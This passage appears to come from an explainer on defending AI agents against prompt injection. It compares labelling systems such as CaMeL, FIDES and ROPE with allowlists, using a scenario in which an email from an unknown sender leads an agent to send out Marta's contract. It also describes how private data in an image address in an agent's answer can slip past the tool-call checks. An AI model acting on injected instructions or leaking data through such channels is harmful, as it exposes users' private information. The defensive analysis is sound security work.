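CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE still stop the agent just before it acts, but they give that check better information, so they refine the last-link strategy more than they replace it. An allowlist checks only that a request is going to Google, whereas a system with labels also tracks that the request contains Marta's contract and that an unknown sender's email prompted it. A single rule can then cover theft, deletion and payment, which blocking outbound channels can't do. CaMeL also works earlier in the chain by preventing the email from changing the plan.

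But the software can check only the effects that someone has anticipated. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless. If the answer contains an image address with private data in it, Marta's browser may send the data out when it loads the image, without any further tool call. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check answers too, but whoever sets up the system has to realise that displaying an answer can contact an outside server. A note in a project tracker may also be labelled as readable only by Marta and Tom while the tracker publishes every note. A CSP would still stop the image from loading, and a sandbox would still block programs that the labelling system doesn't track, so a company that adopts labels has good reason to keep both.
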